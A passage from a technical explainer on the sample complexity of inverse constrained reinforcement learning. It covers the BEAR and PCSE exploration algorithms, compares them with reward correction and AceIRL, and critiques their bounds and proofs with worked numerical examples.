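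The bound grows with 1/(1−γ)⁶, because σ, which is squared, contains 1/(1−γ)², and accumulating the costs over time contributes another 1/(1−γ)². Making the effective horizon ten times longer therefore multiplies the bound by about a million. With the safer limit on ζ, the exponent would be 8. BEAR, which must reach a state before sampling it, has a bound of nearly the same form.

For a concrete figure, take the values used above and ε = 0.1. The 200 pairs could be a five-by-five grid with eight directions of movement. Then

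$$\sigma=\frac{0.9}{0.01}\left(\frac{3.9}{0.1}+0.1\right)=3{,}519$$

and σ²/((1−γ)²ε²) is about 1.24 × 10¹¹. The logarithm ℓ comes to about 70, so N is about 4.3 × 10¹² samples per pair, or 8.7 × 10¹⁴ in total. A simulator that produces a million transitions per second would need more than 27 years to learn the constraints on 25 cells. Changing one value at a time gives:

| Change from the example | σ | Samples per pair |
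|---|---|---|
| None | 3,519 | 4.3 × 10¹² |
| ε = 0.2 | 3,519 | 1.0 × 10¹² |
| Smallest advantage 0.01 | 35,109 | 4.9 × 10¹⁴ |
| γ = 0.5 | 71 | 4.8 × 10⁷ |
| γ = 0.99 | 395,109 | 7.7 × 10¹⁸ |

These figures are too pessimistic to serve as a sampling budget, because every step of the derivation uses the worst case. For instance, Hoeffding's inequality is applied as if the total future reward could vary between 0 and 10, but in a task with a single reward of 1 at the goal, it never exceeds 1. Correcting for that alone would cut the number of samples by a factor of about 100. The estimates also converge much faster than the inequality implies where moves nearly always succeed. The bound does show how the number of samples grows, which is with the square of 1/ε, roughly with the square of the inverse smallest advantage, and very steeply with the horizon.

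The accuracy criterion is also stricter than necessary for a hard constraint, which requires only the correct sign of each reward advantage. In the example, all the signs are correct if every advantage is off by less than 0.1. To guarantee this, the same inequalities require about 3 × 10⁸ samples per pair. That is still a very large number, but it is more than 10,000 times smaller than 4.3 × 10¹², because the other samples are needed only to estimate the exact size of the costs.

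The stopping rule also has a practical flaw, because it uses σ, which contains the smallest true reward advantage. This number is unknown to a learner in an unknown environment, so the learner would have to assume a lower bound on it in advance.

### Learning a reward correction instead of a cost

Much of the expense comes from the reward advantage, so one might look for a method that doesn't need it. Many ICRL algorithms solve three nested problems. They adjust the cost c, a multiplier λ that sets how heavily costs weigh against rewards, and the policy:

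$$\max_{c}\;\max_{\lambda}\;\min_{\pi}\;\;J(\pi^E,\,r-\lambda c)-J(\pi,\,r-\lambda c)$$

J is the expected discounted total of r − λc. The cost and the multiplier appear only as a product, so a learner can fit the product directly as a change to the reward, which leaves two nested problems. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024) tested this in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Yue, Wang and colleagues report that Hugessen et al. found the simpler method performed no worse and was the better solver.

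Yue, Wang and colleagues call the method inverse reward correction and compare it with ICRL. The learner looks for a correction Δr such that the expert's policy is optimal for the reward r + Δr, with no constraint at all. They prove that uniform sampling then needs at most on the order of

$$\frac{4\gamma^2R_{\max}^2\,SA}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\varepsilon^2}$$

samples, which is smaller than the ICRL bound by a factor of 1/(1−γ)². The saving arises because the learner only needs to know which actions the expert avoids. It can penalise all of them without finding out which would have earned more reward.

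In the numerical example, this bound is about 3 × 10⁸ samples per pair, so the gap is a factor of about 13,000. A factor of 100 comes from 1/(1−γ)², and most of the rest comes from dividing by the smallest advantage, which the reward correction does not involve. If the smallest advantage were 1 instead of 0.1, the gap would be about 120.

Yue, Wang and colleagues conclude that reward correction has lower sample complexity than ICRL, but they have shown only that its upper bound is lower. The ICRL bound may be looser, and only a lower bound for ICRL could settle whether it is. Their experiments do support their conclusion, however.

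### What the correction loses in a new environment

A penalty can stop working when the rewards change, as the example of the two paths past a crossing showed. Yue, Wang and colleagues give a small example on a grid two cells wide and five long, with γ = 0.7. A forbidden cell lies directly between the start and the goal, which gives a reward of 10. A correction of −3 on the forbidden cell is enough to reproduce the expert's behaviour. In the cell before it, going straight on is worth −3 + 0.7·7 = 1.9 and stepping aside is worth 0.7·3.43 = 2.401, so the agent steps aside.

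They then move the correction to an environment where the goal's reward is 20 and four of the cells have some random movement. Going straight on is now worth 6.8 and stepping aside 4.046, so the agent enters the forbidden cell. Even without random movement or any other change, raising the goal's reward from 10 to just over 12 is enough to make the agent enter that cell. The transfer guarantee for hard constraints covers this case, so an inferred cost function would have kept the agent out.

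A correction of −1,000 instead of −3 would also have reproduced the expert's behaviour, and it would still have worked after the move. But the learner would then have to decide which actions deserve such a large penalty. If it penalises everything the expert avoided, it returns to the trivial solution of forbidding all of it. If it penalises only the actions that would have earned more reward, it needs the reward advantage and loses most of the saving in samples. The possibility of a larger correction therefore weakens the case against reward correction as a format, but not the argument that safe transfer requires the extra information.

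Under a soft constraint, inferred costs lose their guarantee too. Suppose, ignoring discounting, that the budget is 0.8 and the true cost of entering a cell is 1 per visit. An inferred cost of 0.85 is enough to rule out a path that always enters the cell once. In a new environment, the same path enters the cell with probability 0.9. The inferred total is then 0.85 · 0.9 = 0.765, which is within the budget, so the agent takes the path and violates the constraint, because the true total is 0.9. The exact size of the cost, and therefore the target accuracy ε, matters in this case. Yue and colleagues note on their conference poster that under soft constraints, changes in the transitions can undermine both methods, while changes in the reward affect only the correction.

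### Testing both methods after a move

Yue, Wang and colleagues tested both methods with uniform sampling in four 7×7 gridworlds. Agents could move in eight directions, and the discount factor was 0.7. In the source environments, 5% of moves were random and the goal gave a reward of 1. In the target environments, 10% of moves were random and the goal gave rewards of 2, 7, 7 and 15 across the four gridworlds, in order. The learner never saw a new expert in the target environments, so it had to rely on what it had inferred in the source.

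In the source environments, the reward correction reached good policies in fewer iterations. In the target environments, the corrections produced policies that entered forbidden cells, whereas with the inferred cost functions, discounted costs fell to zero and rewards approached the expert's. These results fit the theory, but a fixed penalty could hardly pass this test because the goal rewards were up to 15 times larger than before. Each curve also averages only three random seeds.

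A further test used smaller changes under a soft constraint. With a budget of 0.015 in the first gridworld, Yue, Wang and colleagues raised the goal's reward from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.2 and kept the transitions fixed. The correction stayed safe up to a reward of 1.4 and was unsafe from 1.6 onwards, while the cost function was safe throughout. This test is more informative than those with large changes because it shows that a correction can tolerate some change in reward, and roughly how much in this case.

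They also ran a continuous test with the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward for the distance it covers. The constraint forbade positions 3 or more units behind the origin. The learner had a fixed set of expert demonstrations and could not query the expert, so the uniform-sampling bounds do not apply. In the target environment, rewards were multiplied by 1.1 and the robot's observations had random noise added. Reward correction again reached zero violations sooner in the source environment but failed to keep the robot safe in the target, while the cost function held up better. The test does not separate the effects of the two changes. A 10% increase in reward should matter only if the penalty was barely large enough to deter violations, so the noise may have caused many of them.

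The experiments support using the two methods in different settings. If the agent will work in the environment where the learner observed the expert, a reward correction seems to be the more sample-efficient choice, which agrees with Hugessen and colleagues' findings. If rewards are likely to change, learning a cost function takes more samples but offers protection that the correction doesn't.

### Lower bounds

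For feasible reward sets, Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli proved how many samples any method must use in the worst case. With episodes of H steps and a generative model, the number is at least on the order of

$$\frac{H^3\,SA}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\log\frac1\delta+S\right)$$

where S is the number of states. They also showed that uniform sampling achieves this up to logarithmic factors. So when a learner wants the entire feasible reward set and can sample anywhere, choosing the samples more cleverly cannot help much in the worst case.

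No comparable bound for feasible cost sets seems to exist yet. Yue and colleagues left it to future work, and the comparison with reward correction contains only upper bounds. The reward result doesn't carry over automatically, because the cost set also excludes negative costs and unnecessary bans. But the cost formula contains the same term, (E − γP)V, so a similar proof may be possible. Some dependence on the smallest advantage looks unavoidable. In a random environment, a learner generally needs on the order of 1/0.01² samples to tell an advantage of +0.01 from one of −0.01, whichever method it uses.

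The bound for rewards suggests where the bound for costs might be off. With 1/(1−γ) in the role of H, the bound for rewards grows with the third power of the horizon and the bound for costs with the sixth, which at γ = 0.9 is a difference of a factor of 1,000. A tighter analysis may therefore be possible, although the two settings are not identical. The bound for rewards also has an extra S in the brackets, because the estimates must work for every reward function in the set simultaneously. The bound for costs has no such term, because Hoeffding's inequality covers only one fixed cost function at a time. The recall condition covers all of them, so a complete proof would probably have to add the term.

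All of these are worst-case results, and they leave open how much a learner can save in a particular environment.

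## Exploring where the constraint estimate is least certain

Without a generative model, the learner has to reach a state before it can sample there, so its exploration policy determines what data it gets. Earlier ICRL methods used general-purpose reinforcement learning exploration rules, which don't measure how uncertain the inferred constraints are.

### Entropy bonuses, random actions and optimism

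An entropy bonus rewards the agent for keeping its choices varied. The agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\,\mathcal H(\pi(\cdot|s_t))\big)\Big],\qquad \mathcal H(\pi(\cdot|s))=-\sum_a\pi(a|s)\log\pi(a|s)$$

The entropy ℋ is largest when all actions are equally likely, and α sets its weight. The best policy then chooses each action with probability proportional to e^{Q(s,a)/α}. In the three-corridor example with α = 0.1, an agent choosing between corridor A, worth 0.73, and corridor C, worth 0.48, takes A about 92% of the time.

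This formula doesn't include sample counts. Suppose the learner has sampled one corridor 4 times and another 400 times. Confidence intervals shrink roughly with the square root of the count, so the first corridor's interval is about 10 times as wide as the second's. If both corridors look equally valuable, the entropy bonus still sends the agent into each half the time.

Choosing actions at random doesn't use the counts either, and it is slow to reach distant states. If the agent can step backward as well as forward, it needs about 400 random steps to reach the end of a 20-cell corridor. The ε-greedy rule usually takes the action that currently looks best, but takes a random one with a small fixed probability. (This ε is unrelated to the target accuracy.) The rule explores mostly around the path the agent already prefers. With two actions and a 10% chance of a random choice, the probability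 that the agent moves against its preference ten times in a row is about 1 in 10 trillion.

Optimistic methods do use counts. An upper confidence bound adds a bonus, typically proportional to 1/√N, to each action's estimated value, and the agent takes the action with the highest sum. Yue and colleagues cite a version of Q-learning by Jin and colleagues (2018) in which the reward lost over T steps grows only as √T. But the agent stops trying an action once its sum falls below another action's. An optimistic agent soon stops trying corridor B, like the reward-seeking learner in the three-corridor example, even though the inference depends on whether B is better than C.

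Optimism works better inside the ICRL loop. Once the algorithm has forbidden A, the agent compares B with C and keeps sampling B until B is clearly worse than C or the algorithm forbids it too. This produces the samples needed to infer the constraint. The agent still has no reason to visit states where a constraint would matter but the reward is low, such as the inside of a detour.

*Uncertainty-aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Liu, 2024) accounts for uncertainty in ICRL, but Yue and colleagues list its method among those that model constraints without studying where to collect data.

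### AceIRL: the same problem for rewards

Early active-learning methods for IRL, such as that of Lopes and colleagues (2009), assumed that the transition probabilities were fully known. Lindner and colleagues' AceIRL, which also infers rewards, must learn these probabilities by exploring. It starts every episode in the same state and acts for H steps, observing where each action leads and what the expert would have done.

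From these observations it calculates a width for the reward of each state-action pair at each time step h:

$$C^h(s,a)=(H-h)\,R_{\max}\,\min\Big\{1,\;2\sqrt{\frac{2\,\ell^h(s,a)}{n^h(s,a)}}\Big\}$$

Here n is the number of samples of the pair at that time step, and ℓ is a slowly growing logarithm. The learner knows every quantity in this formula, but not every quantity in the width for costs. The reward width also becomes useful after far fewer samples. With H = 10, Rmax = 1, 200 pairs and δ = 0.05, it is about 4.7 at the first time step after 1,000 samples, out of a maximum of 10. In the comparable example for costs, the bound after 1,000 samples was about 400, although no cost could exceed 1.

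AceIRL then adds up the widths that a policy could meet from each state onwards:

$$E^h(s,a)=\min\Big\{(H-h)R_{\max},\;C^h(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'|s,a)\,\max_{a'}E^{h+1}(s',a')\Big\}$$

This is the usual recursion for finding the best policy, with widths in place of rewards. The simpler version, AceIRL Greedy, always takes the action with the largest E and stops when four times the largest E at the start is at most ε. Its sample bound is of the same order as that of uniform sampling with a generative model.

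AceIRL Greedy can oversample one area when it runs one policy for several episodes before planning again. Suppose it has sampled one corridor 4 times and another 9 times, and that the width after N samples is 1/√N. The widths are 0.5 and 0.33, so it spends the next 50 episodes in the first corridor. This reduces the first width to 0.14 but leaves the second at 0.33. A split of about 28 and 22 episodes would have reduced both to 0.18.

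The full version of AceIRL therefore predicts how often a policy will visit each pair during the next batch and chooses the policy that leaves the least uncertainty afterwards. It also considers only the uncertainty about policies that could still be optimal, an idea that PCSE later adapts to constraints. Lindner and colleagues show that the learner can find this policy by convex optimisation. The sample bound becomes the smaller of two terms:

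$$n\lesssim\min\Big\{\frac{H^5R_{\max}^2SA}{\varepsilon^2},\;\frac{H^4R_{\max}^2SA\,\varepsilon_{\tau-1}^2}{\min(A^*)^2\,\varepsilon^2}\Big\}$$

A* is the advantage of an action relative to the best one, and ε_{τ−1} is the accuracy one round before the algorithm stops. If the best action is much better than the others, the second term can be much smaller than the first. The minimum has to exclude the optimal actions, because their advantage is zero and would make the second term infinite.

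In simulations, Lindner and colleagues counted the samples each method needed until the policy for the inferred reward had a normalised regret below 0.4, where 0 is optimal and 1 is the worst possible. Four Paths consists of four chains of states with random transition probabilities, one of which leads to a reward. These are averages over 50 random seeds:

| Environment | Episodes per batch | Random exploration | AceIRL Greedy | Full AceIRL |
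|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Paths | 50 | 17,840 | 24,180 | 10,780 |
| Four Paths | 200 | 17,840 | 52,000 | 16,160 |
| Double Chain | 50 | 23,640 | 16,240 | 11,580 |
| Double Chain | 200 | 23,640 | 37,200 | 20,400 |

AceIRL Greedy did worse than random exploration in Four Paths, and with long batches it also did worse in the other environment. The full version did best throughout, though its lead over random exploration nearly disappeared in Four Paths with batches of 200 episodes. In a small gridworld and in random environments, where the policy could change after every episode, all three methods needed about the same number of samples.

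Uniform sampling with a generative model needed about 1,900 samples in Four Paths, less than a fifth of what full AceIRL used. The two methods have the same worst-case bound, but AceIRL needed far more samples here because it had to reach each state by moving through the environment.

### A flaw in AceIRL's accuracy criterion

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) write in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* that AceIRL's learning framework "suffers from a major issue". They credit the observation to Zhao, Wang and Bai's paper on whether IRL is harder than standard reinforcement learning, but their summary doesn't explain the issue. At least one serious problem follows directly from AceIRL's definition of accuracy, which may be the one they mean.

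AceIRL's precision condition is supposed to rule out recovered rewards that are far from every true one. For each recovered reward r̂, with an optimal policy π̂*, it requires

$$\inf_{r}\;\sup_{\pi^*}\;\max_a\big|Q_r^{\pi^*}(s_0,a)-Q_r^{\hat\pi^*}(s_0,a)\big|\le\varepsilon$$

where r ranges over the true feasible set and π* over the policies optimal under r. Both action values use the same reward r. But the true set always contains the reward that is zero everywhere, under which every policy has a value of zero. Choosing this r makes the difference zero for any r̂, so the condition can never fail.

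The recall condition isn't much stricter. Suppose the expert is deterministic and the learner knows the expert's choice in every state, but not where any action leads. A reward of 1 for each expert action and 0 for every other action makes the expert's policy the only optimal one, whatever the transition probabilities are. This reward therefore belongs to the recovered set, and its optimal policy is also optimal under every true reward, so the recall condition also holds with an error of zero.

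A learner that has only watched the expert can therefore fully meet the criterion. That learner couldn't settle the question of the carrot and the treasure, which exploration is meant to settle, and the criterion doesn't require it to. AceIRL's sample bound may still be valid, but it applies to a much easier task than the one intended. The simulations don't depend on the criterion, because they measure the regret of an actual policy.

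BEAR does not have this flaw. For every state and action, Yue and colleagues compare the cost of the same policy under two different cost functions. If the learner wrongly assigns a cost of 1 to a harmless detour, every true cost function assigns it 0, so the difference is 1 and the precision condition correctly fails. Observing the expert isn't enough to meet the criterion, because the learner also needs the sign of each reward advantage, which depends on where actions lead.

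BEAR does inherit a smaller wording error. Both papers state that the width bounds the difference between any true cost function and any estimated one. This is false even with perfect data, because costs of 1 and 2 for the same shortcut can both belong to the feasible set. Yue and colleagues prove the bound only for a true and an estimated cost function built from the same ζ and V. That is enough for their criterion, which requires only that each cost function in either set be close to at least one in the other.

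### BEAR step by step

The inputs to BEAR are the target accuracy ε, the failure probability δ and the number of steps per episode. The algorithm repeats five steps:

1. Calculate the confidence width 𝒞(s,a) of every pair from the counts so far.
2. Treat the widths as rewards and find the policy with the largest expected discounted total.
3. Run this policy for a fixed number of episodes, recording each next state and the expert's choice in each visited state.
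4. Update the counts, the estimated transition probabilities, the estimated expert policy and the widths.
5. Divide the largest width by 1 − γ. Stop if the result is at most ε, and otherwise start again.

In symbols, the exploration policy solves

$$\pi_k\in\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,\mathcal C_k(s_t,a_t)\Big]=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho^{\pi}(s,a)\,\mathcal C_k(s,a)$$

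The discounted sum of widths along a policy's path is largest for policies that reach poorly known state-action pairs and spend time there. If each step's cost estimate is off by at most its width, this sum is also an upper bound on the error in the policy's estimated total cost. BEAR runs the policy with the largest bound, which produces data on the pairs responsible for it. Once the largest bound is small, the estimated total cost of every policy from the start state is accurate.

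Suppose there are two corridors of five cells each, with 4 samples per cell in the first and 400 in the second, and the widths are again 1/√N. With γ = 0.9, the discounted widths along the first corridor sum to 0.5 · (1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9⁴), or about 2.05, and those along the second sum to about 0.2, so BEAR chooses the first. With batches of 50 episodes, it keeps choosing the first corridor for eight batches, until each cell there has 404 samples, and then switches to the second. An entropy bonus would have divided the same 400 episodes evenly, leaving 204 samples per cell in the first corridor and 600 in the second.

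BEAR plans with the current widths, as AceIRL Greedy does, without predicting how they will shrink during the batch. The results in Four Paths suggest that long batches could hurt its performance. Shorter batches would reduce the problem but require planning more often.

Two pairs have different widths only if their counts differ, because every other quantity in the formula is the same for all pairs. Neither the known reward nor the expert's behaviour affects where BEAR explores. It explores the thirty-step corridor as thoroughly as corridor B, even though the thirty-step corridor could never beat the expert's route. In effect, BEAR is a form of reward-free exploration, in which a learner collects data good enough for any reward it might receive later.

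Ignoring the expert may look wasteful, but it isn't always so in the worst case. Lazzati and colleagues study a version of IRL in which the learner must judge, for any proposed reward, how far the expert is from optimal under it. Their algorithm, CATY-IRL, doesn't use the demonstrations at all while exploring. With finitely many states, its number of exploration episodes is nevertheless of the order

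$$\frac{H^3SA}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(S+\log\frac1\delta\Big)$$

and they prove that no algorithm can do better, apart from logarithmic factors, if it must be able to judge all rewards. There is no such proof for constraints yet. In a particular environment, knowing the expert can still save many samples.

### From expected visits to a sample bound

Under forward exploration, the learner chooses only a policy, and the number of visits to each pair is partly a matter of chance. The proof for BEAR therefore works with pseudo-counts, the expected numbers of visits under the policies run so far:

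$$\bar N_k(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{h}\Pr\nolimits_{\pi_i}(s_h=s,\,a_h=a)$$

A concentration inequality from Kaufmann and colleagues (2021) links these to the actual counts. With probability at least 1 − δ/2, the following holds for all pairs and all rounds:

$$N_k(s,a)\ge\tfrac12\,\bar N_k(s,a)-\log\frac{2SA}{\delta}$$

With 200 pairs and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is about 9. A pair with 100 expected visits therefore has at least 41 actual ones. From 36 expected visits onwards, the actual count is at least a quarter of the expected one. Below that, the learner may have no samples at all, but a width never exceeds Cmax, so a bound is still available. Combining the two cases gives

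$$\mathcal C_k(s,a)\le\Big[\frac{2\,\check\sigma^{2}}{\bar N_k(s,a)}\;\bar\ell_k(s,a)\Big]^{1/2},\qquad\check\sigma=\max\{\sigma,\sqrt2\,C_{\max}\}$$

where ℓ̄ is the same logarithm as before with the pseudo-count in place of the count. Setting the right-hand side divided by 1 − γ equal to ε gives the number of expected visits per pair. Yue and colleagues add this up over all pairs and obtain their theorem. If BEAR stops with accuracy ε, then with probability at least 1 − δ it meets the accuracy criterion after at most

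$$n\lesssim\frac{\check\sigma^2\,SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\varepsilon^2}$$

samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. Since σ is normally far larger than √2·Cmax, this is the same order as for uniform sampling with a generative model. The number of visits per pair is about four times larger, because the actual count may be only a quarter of the expected one. BEAR's advantage is that it works without the simulator. The theorem does not promise fewer samples than uniform sampling would need.

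The last step of the preprint's proof is invalid, however. The stopping rule guarantees that each pair has a minimum number of expected visits when BEAR stops, and the proof adds up these minimums as if no pair had more. This is correct under uniform sampling, where all counts are equal. But a learner that moves from state to state can visit some pairs many times for each visit to another, so the sum is a lower bound on the number of samples, not an upper bound.

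An example shows that the gap can be arbitrarily large. Every episode starts in a hall with a single action, which nearly always leads to the exit but one time in a million leads to a cellar, where the learner has several actions to test. Each visit to the cellar takes about a million episodes on average, and more if the probability of reaching it is lower. The bound stays the same because it includes the number of state-action pairs but not how hard they are to reach. If the cellar is unreachable, its confidence widths never shrink and BEAR never stops. The theorem doesn't cover that case because it applies only to runs that stop.

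The cause is the accuracy criterion, which requires accurate costs from every state, however rare. Yue and colleagues give an alternative stopping rule, under which the total width that a policy accumulates from the start must be at most ε. The cellar would then hardly matter, because it adds at most 10 · 10⁻⁶ to the total at γ = 0.9 and Cmax = 1. But their proof that this rule meets the criterion requires the rule to hold for every possible starting point, including the cellar.

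A bound of the claimed order could probably still hold if errors were measured only from the actual start state. AceIRL does this, on the grounds that a wrong reward in a hard-to-reach state does little harm. The same argument works for constraints as long as the new agent starts in the same place and the environment stays the same. If a new environment makes those states easier to reach, the agent will enter them more often, even though the learner never had to find out what is prohibited there.

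### What the learner cannot know

BEAR's formulas contain two quantities that a learner in an unknown environment doesn't have: the true transition probabilities and the smallest reward advantage.

The learner needs the transition probabilities to plan, because the policy that collects the most width depends on where actions lead. Yue and colleagues write that any reinforcement-learning solver will do. A solver that learns by trial and error uses additional samples, which they put at the order of SA/((1−γ)³ε²) and consider negligible. In the running example with γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and 200 pairs, this is about 2 × 10⁷, compared with 2.5 × 10¹³ for the main bound. But BEAR solves a new planning problem in every round, so the total number of additional samples is comparatively small only if there are far fewer than a million rounds. They also take this figure from the analysis of uniform sampling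 with a generative model, and a solver that has to reach states by acting in the environment may need more.

Planning with the estimated transition probabilities, as AceIRL does, takes no additional samples, but it can undervalue actions the learner has never tried. The usual estimate assigns these actions a probability of zero for every next state, so the planner counts no width after the first step. An untried action then has a value of at most 1, its own width, while circling among pairs with a width of 0.5 has a value of 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5, so the planner would choose to circle. To prevent this, the learner can give untried actions the largest possible total, Cmax/(1−γ), which is 10 here. AceIRL doesn't have this problem because its width for an untried action already covers all the remaining steps.

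The widths and the stopping rule both depend on the smallest reward advantage through σ, but the algorithm doesn't take this advantage as an input. If the same σ multiplies all widths, the learner can leave it out when choosing where to explore, because the policy with the largest total width stays the same.

But this works only without the cap at Cmax. With σ = 3,519, as in the running example, a pair's width stays at the cap of 1 until the learner has sampled it about 3 × 10⁸ times. Until some pair reaches that count, all widths are equal and every policy has the same total, so BEAR can select any policy, including one that keeps the agent in a corner. Anyone implementing BEAR therefore has to remove the cap during planning or use a much smaller σ than the theory requires.

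The stopping rule does need σ. Estimating the smallest advantage from the data can fail when a slippery route is exactly as good as the expert's. The route's true advantage is zero, which the formula for σ excludes, but its estimate is almost never exactly zero and shrinks roughly as 1/√N as data accumulate. The estimated σ then grows roughly as √N, which cancels the decrease in the widths, so BEAR never stops.

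Assuming a lower limit on the advantage avoids this. If the limit is too high, BEAR stops too early and the guarantee doesn't hold. If it is ten times too low, BEAR needs about a hundred times as many samples. The remaining option is to stop after a fixed number of samples, which doesn't change how BEAR chooses where to explore but doesn't guarantee that the constraints are accurate to within ε.

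## Restricting exploration to policies that could still be optimal

BEAR uses samples on clearly suboptimal policies, such as those that take the thirty-step corridor. That route is worth at most 0.9²⁹, or about 0.05, compared with 0.48 for the expert's route. Yue and colleagues give this as their reason for a second algorithm, PCSE, since only potentially optimal policies matter. Like BEAR, PCSE looks for the policy with the largest total confidence width, but only among policies that pass a cost filter and a reward filter.

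### The two filters

In round k, a policy π passes if it meets both of these conditions from every state s:

$$\hat V^{c,\pi}(s)-\hat V^{c,\min}(s)\le 4\varepsilon_k+b$$

$$\hat V^{r,\pi}(s)-\hat V^{r,\hat\pi^*}(s)\ge-\mathfrak R_k$$

Hats mark values that the learner calculates from its current estimates. V̂^{c,min} is the lowest expected cost of any policy, which is normally zero. π̂* is the policy that earns the most reward within the budget, according to these estimates. ε_k is the current accuracy, meaning the largest total width of any policy that passed the previous round, and $\mathfrak R_k$ is a slack for errors in the estimated rewards.

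The cost filter removes policies that clearly break a constraint the learner has already inferred. Such policies cannot be optimal, so estimating their cost more precisely is of little use. The reward filter removes policies that stay within the budget but whose reward is too low to be optimal.

Suppose that steps in corridor B succeed 60% of the time, which makes B worth about 0.40. The cost filter excludes A once the learner infers that A is forbidden. The thirty-step corridor earns 0.43 less than the expert's route, so the reward filter excludes it once the slack falls below 0.43. Corridor B earns only 0.08 less than the expert's route, so it stays in the search much longer. The learner needs B to stay because it has not yet determined whether B is forbidden.

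### How the cost slack shrinks

At the start, ε₀ is 1/(4(1−γ)), which is 2.5 for γ = 0.9. The slack is then at least 10, which is the highest possible total cost when each step costs at most 1, so every policy passes. Each batch of data reduces the widths and therefore ε_k, which lowers the slack and excludes more policies. The next ε_k is a maximum over this smaller group, so it can fall even if the widths stay the same.

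With a hard constraint and a cost of 1 for entering a forbidden cell, an ε_k below 0.25 is enough for the filter to exclude every policy that is certain to enter the cell. Such a policy has a cost of at least 1 from the neighbouring cell, which exceeds the slack of 4ε_k. Policies that enter only some of the time can still pass if their probability of entering is at most 80% at ε_k = 0.2, or 40% at ε_k = 0.1.

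These figures depend on the cost function the learner picks from the recovered set. A cost of 0.01 for the same cell would fit a hard constraint equally well, but the filter would have no effect on that cell until ε_k was below 0.0025. The constants in the widths matter too. In the running example, with σ = 3,519, the slack stays above 10 until the learner has sampled every pair more than 5 billion times. Implementing PCSE therefore requires a much smaller σ, as with BEAR.

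### Why the best policy passes the cost filter

A filter that excluded the true optimal policy π* would direct exploration away from the behaviour that the constraints are meant to explain. The cost filter keeps π*. The true cost of π* exceeds that of the lowest-cost policy by at most b, and the estimated cost of each of the two is off by at most ε_k. The estimated difference is therefore at most 2ε_k + b, which is within the filter's slack.

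The other 2ε_k of slack accounts for changes in later rounds. As the estimates improve, the estimated cost of any policy that was still in the search can move by up to 2ε_k from its value in round k, so the difference between two policies' estimated costs can change by up to 4ε_k. If a policy's estimated cost is now more than 4ε_k + b above the lowest, the policy will still be over the budget in every later round, so the learner can discard it permanently. Yue and colleagues adapt this argument from the IRL work of Metelli and colleagues.

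The 2024 preprint gives the slack as 4ε_k + b in the main text but as 4ε_k + 2b in the appendix, where the proof counts the budget b twice. The two values are equal for hard constraints. For soft constraints, the smaller slack seems enough if the proof compares π* directly with the lowest-cost policy.

Soft constraints raise a more serious problem, because an optimal policy only has to stay within the budget from the starting state, while the filter checks every state. Suppose a robot reaches a junction in one run out of ten, where it can take a shortcut with cost 1 or a detour with cost 0. With b = 0.1 and no discounting, the best policy takes the shortcut and uses the whole budget. But from the junction, its cost is 1 higher than the lowest possible, so the filter excludes it once ε_k falls below 0.225. This cannot happen under a hard constraint, because the best policy then has zero cost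 from every state it can reach.

### Problems with the reward filter

The slack of the reward filter is

$$\mathfrak R_k=\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\|P-\hat P_k\|_\infty+\frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\|\pi^*-\hat\pi^*_k\|_\infty$$

where each norm is the largest sum of absolute errors in any row. The first term covers errors in the estimated values of π* and π̂*. The second covers the real difference in reward between them. Before the learner has discovered that A is forbidden, for example, π̂* takes A and earns 0.25 more than π* does. Together, the two terms ensure that π* falls short of π̂* by at most $\mathfrak R_k$, so it passes.

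In the preprint, however, the condition reads "at least $+\mathfrak R_k$", without the minus sign. A policy would then have to beat the best safe policy by a margin. No policy could do so in the first round, because nothing looks forbidden yet and π̂* already has the highest estimated reward of all policies. The accompanying proof shows that every policy that passes earns at least as much true reward as π*, but not that π* itself passes. The minus sign fits the surrounding text, where the stated aim is to keep policies whose value is close to the estimated best, and the conference poster, where Yue and colleagues say that PCSE restricts exploration to "plausibly optimal policies".

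Even with the sign corrected, the slack is too large to be useful. If π* and π̂* are deterministic and choose different actions in a single state, the distance between them is 2, even if the choice barely affects the reward. With γ = 0.9 and Rmax = 1, the second term is then 180, while two policies can differ in value by at most 10. The filter therefore excludes nothing until the two policies agree in every state, which may never happen if two routes are equally good.

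The first term depends on the worst estimate anywhere in the environment. To exclude the thirty-step corridor, this term must be below 0.43, so the transition error of every state-action pair must be below about 0.0024. If the floor of the long corridor is slippery and steps succeed 60% of the time, this takes roughly 170,000 samples of each step there. The learner could therefore stop exploring the corridor only after the heavy sampling that PCSE is supposed to avoid.

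The learner also cannot calculate the slack, because it doesn't know P or π*. Comparing each policy with the estimated expert instead of π̂* would solve part of this problem. The expert is optimal by assumption, and if it is deterministic, one observation per state reveals its policy exactly, so the second term disappears. The remaining term could use only the errors along the routes of the two policies being compared. With these changes, the filter would do what the corridor example requires, but the preprint contains no proof for this version.

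### Finding the exploration policy

PCSE now has to find, among the policies that pass, the one with the largest total width. Searching over policies directly is awkward, since changing an action in one state changes how often the agent visits all the later ones. The occupancy measure avoids this. If x(s,a) is the share of discounted time that the policy spends on a pair, the total width, cost and reward are all weighted sums of x, and the task is a linear program:

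$$\max_{x\ge0}\;\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,\mathcal C(s,a)$$

subject to

$$\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,\hat c(s,a)\le(1-\gamma)\big(\hat V^{c,\min}+4\varepsilon_k+b\big)$$

$$\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,r(s,a)\ge(1-\gamma)\big(\hat V^{r,\hat\pi^*}-\mathfrak R_k\big)$$

The factor 1 − γ converts discounted totals into shares of discounted time. With γ = 0.9, b = 0 and ε_k = 0.2, the right-hand side of the cost condition is 0.1 · 0.8 = 0.08, so the agent may spend at most 8% of its discounted time on pairs with a cost of 1. Both conditions apply only from the actual start, which makes them more lenient than the filters. The best policy in the junction example would satisfy both conditions.

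A further condition is necessary because not every x belongs to a policy. The time spent in a state has to equal the time that flows into it:

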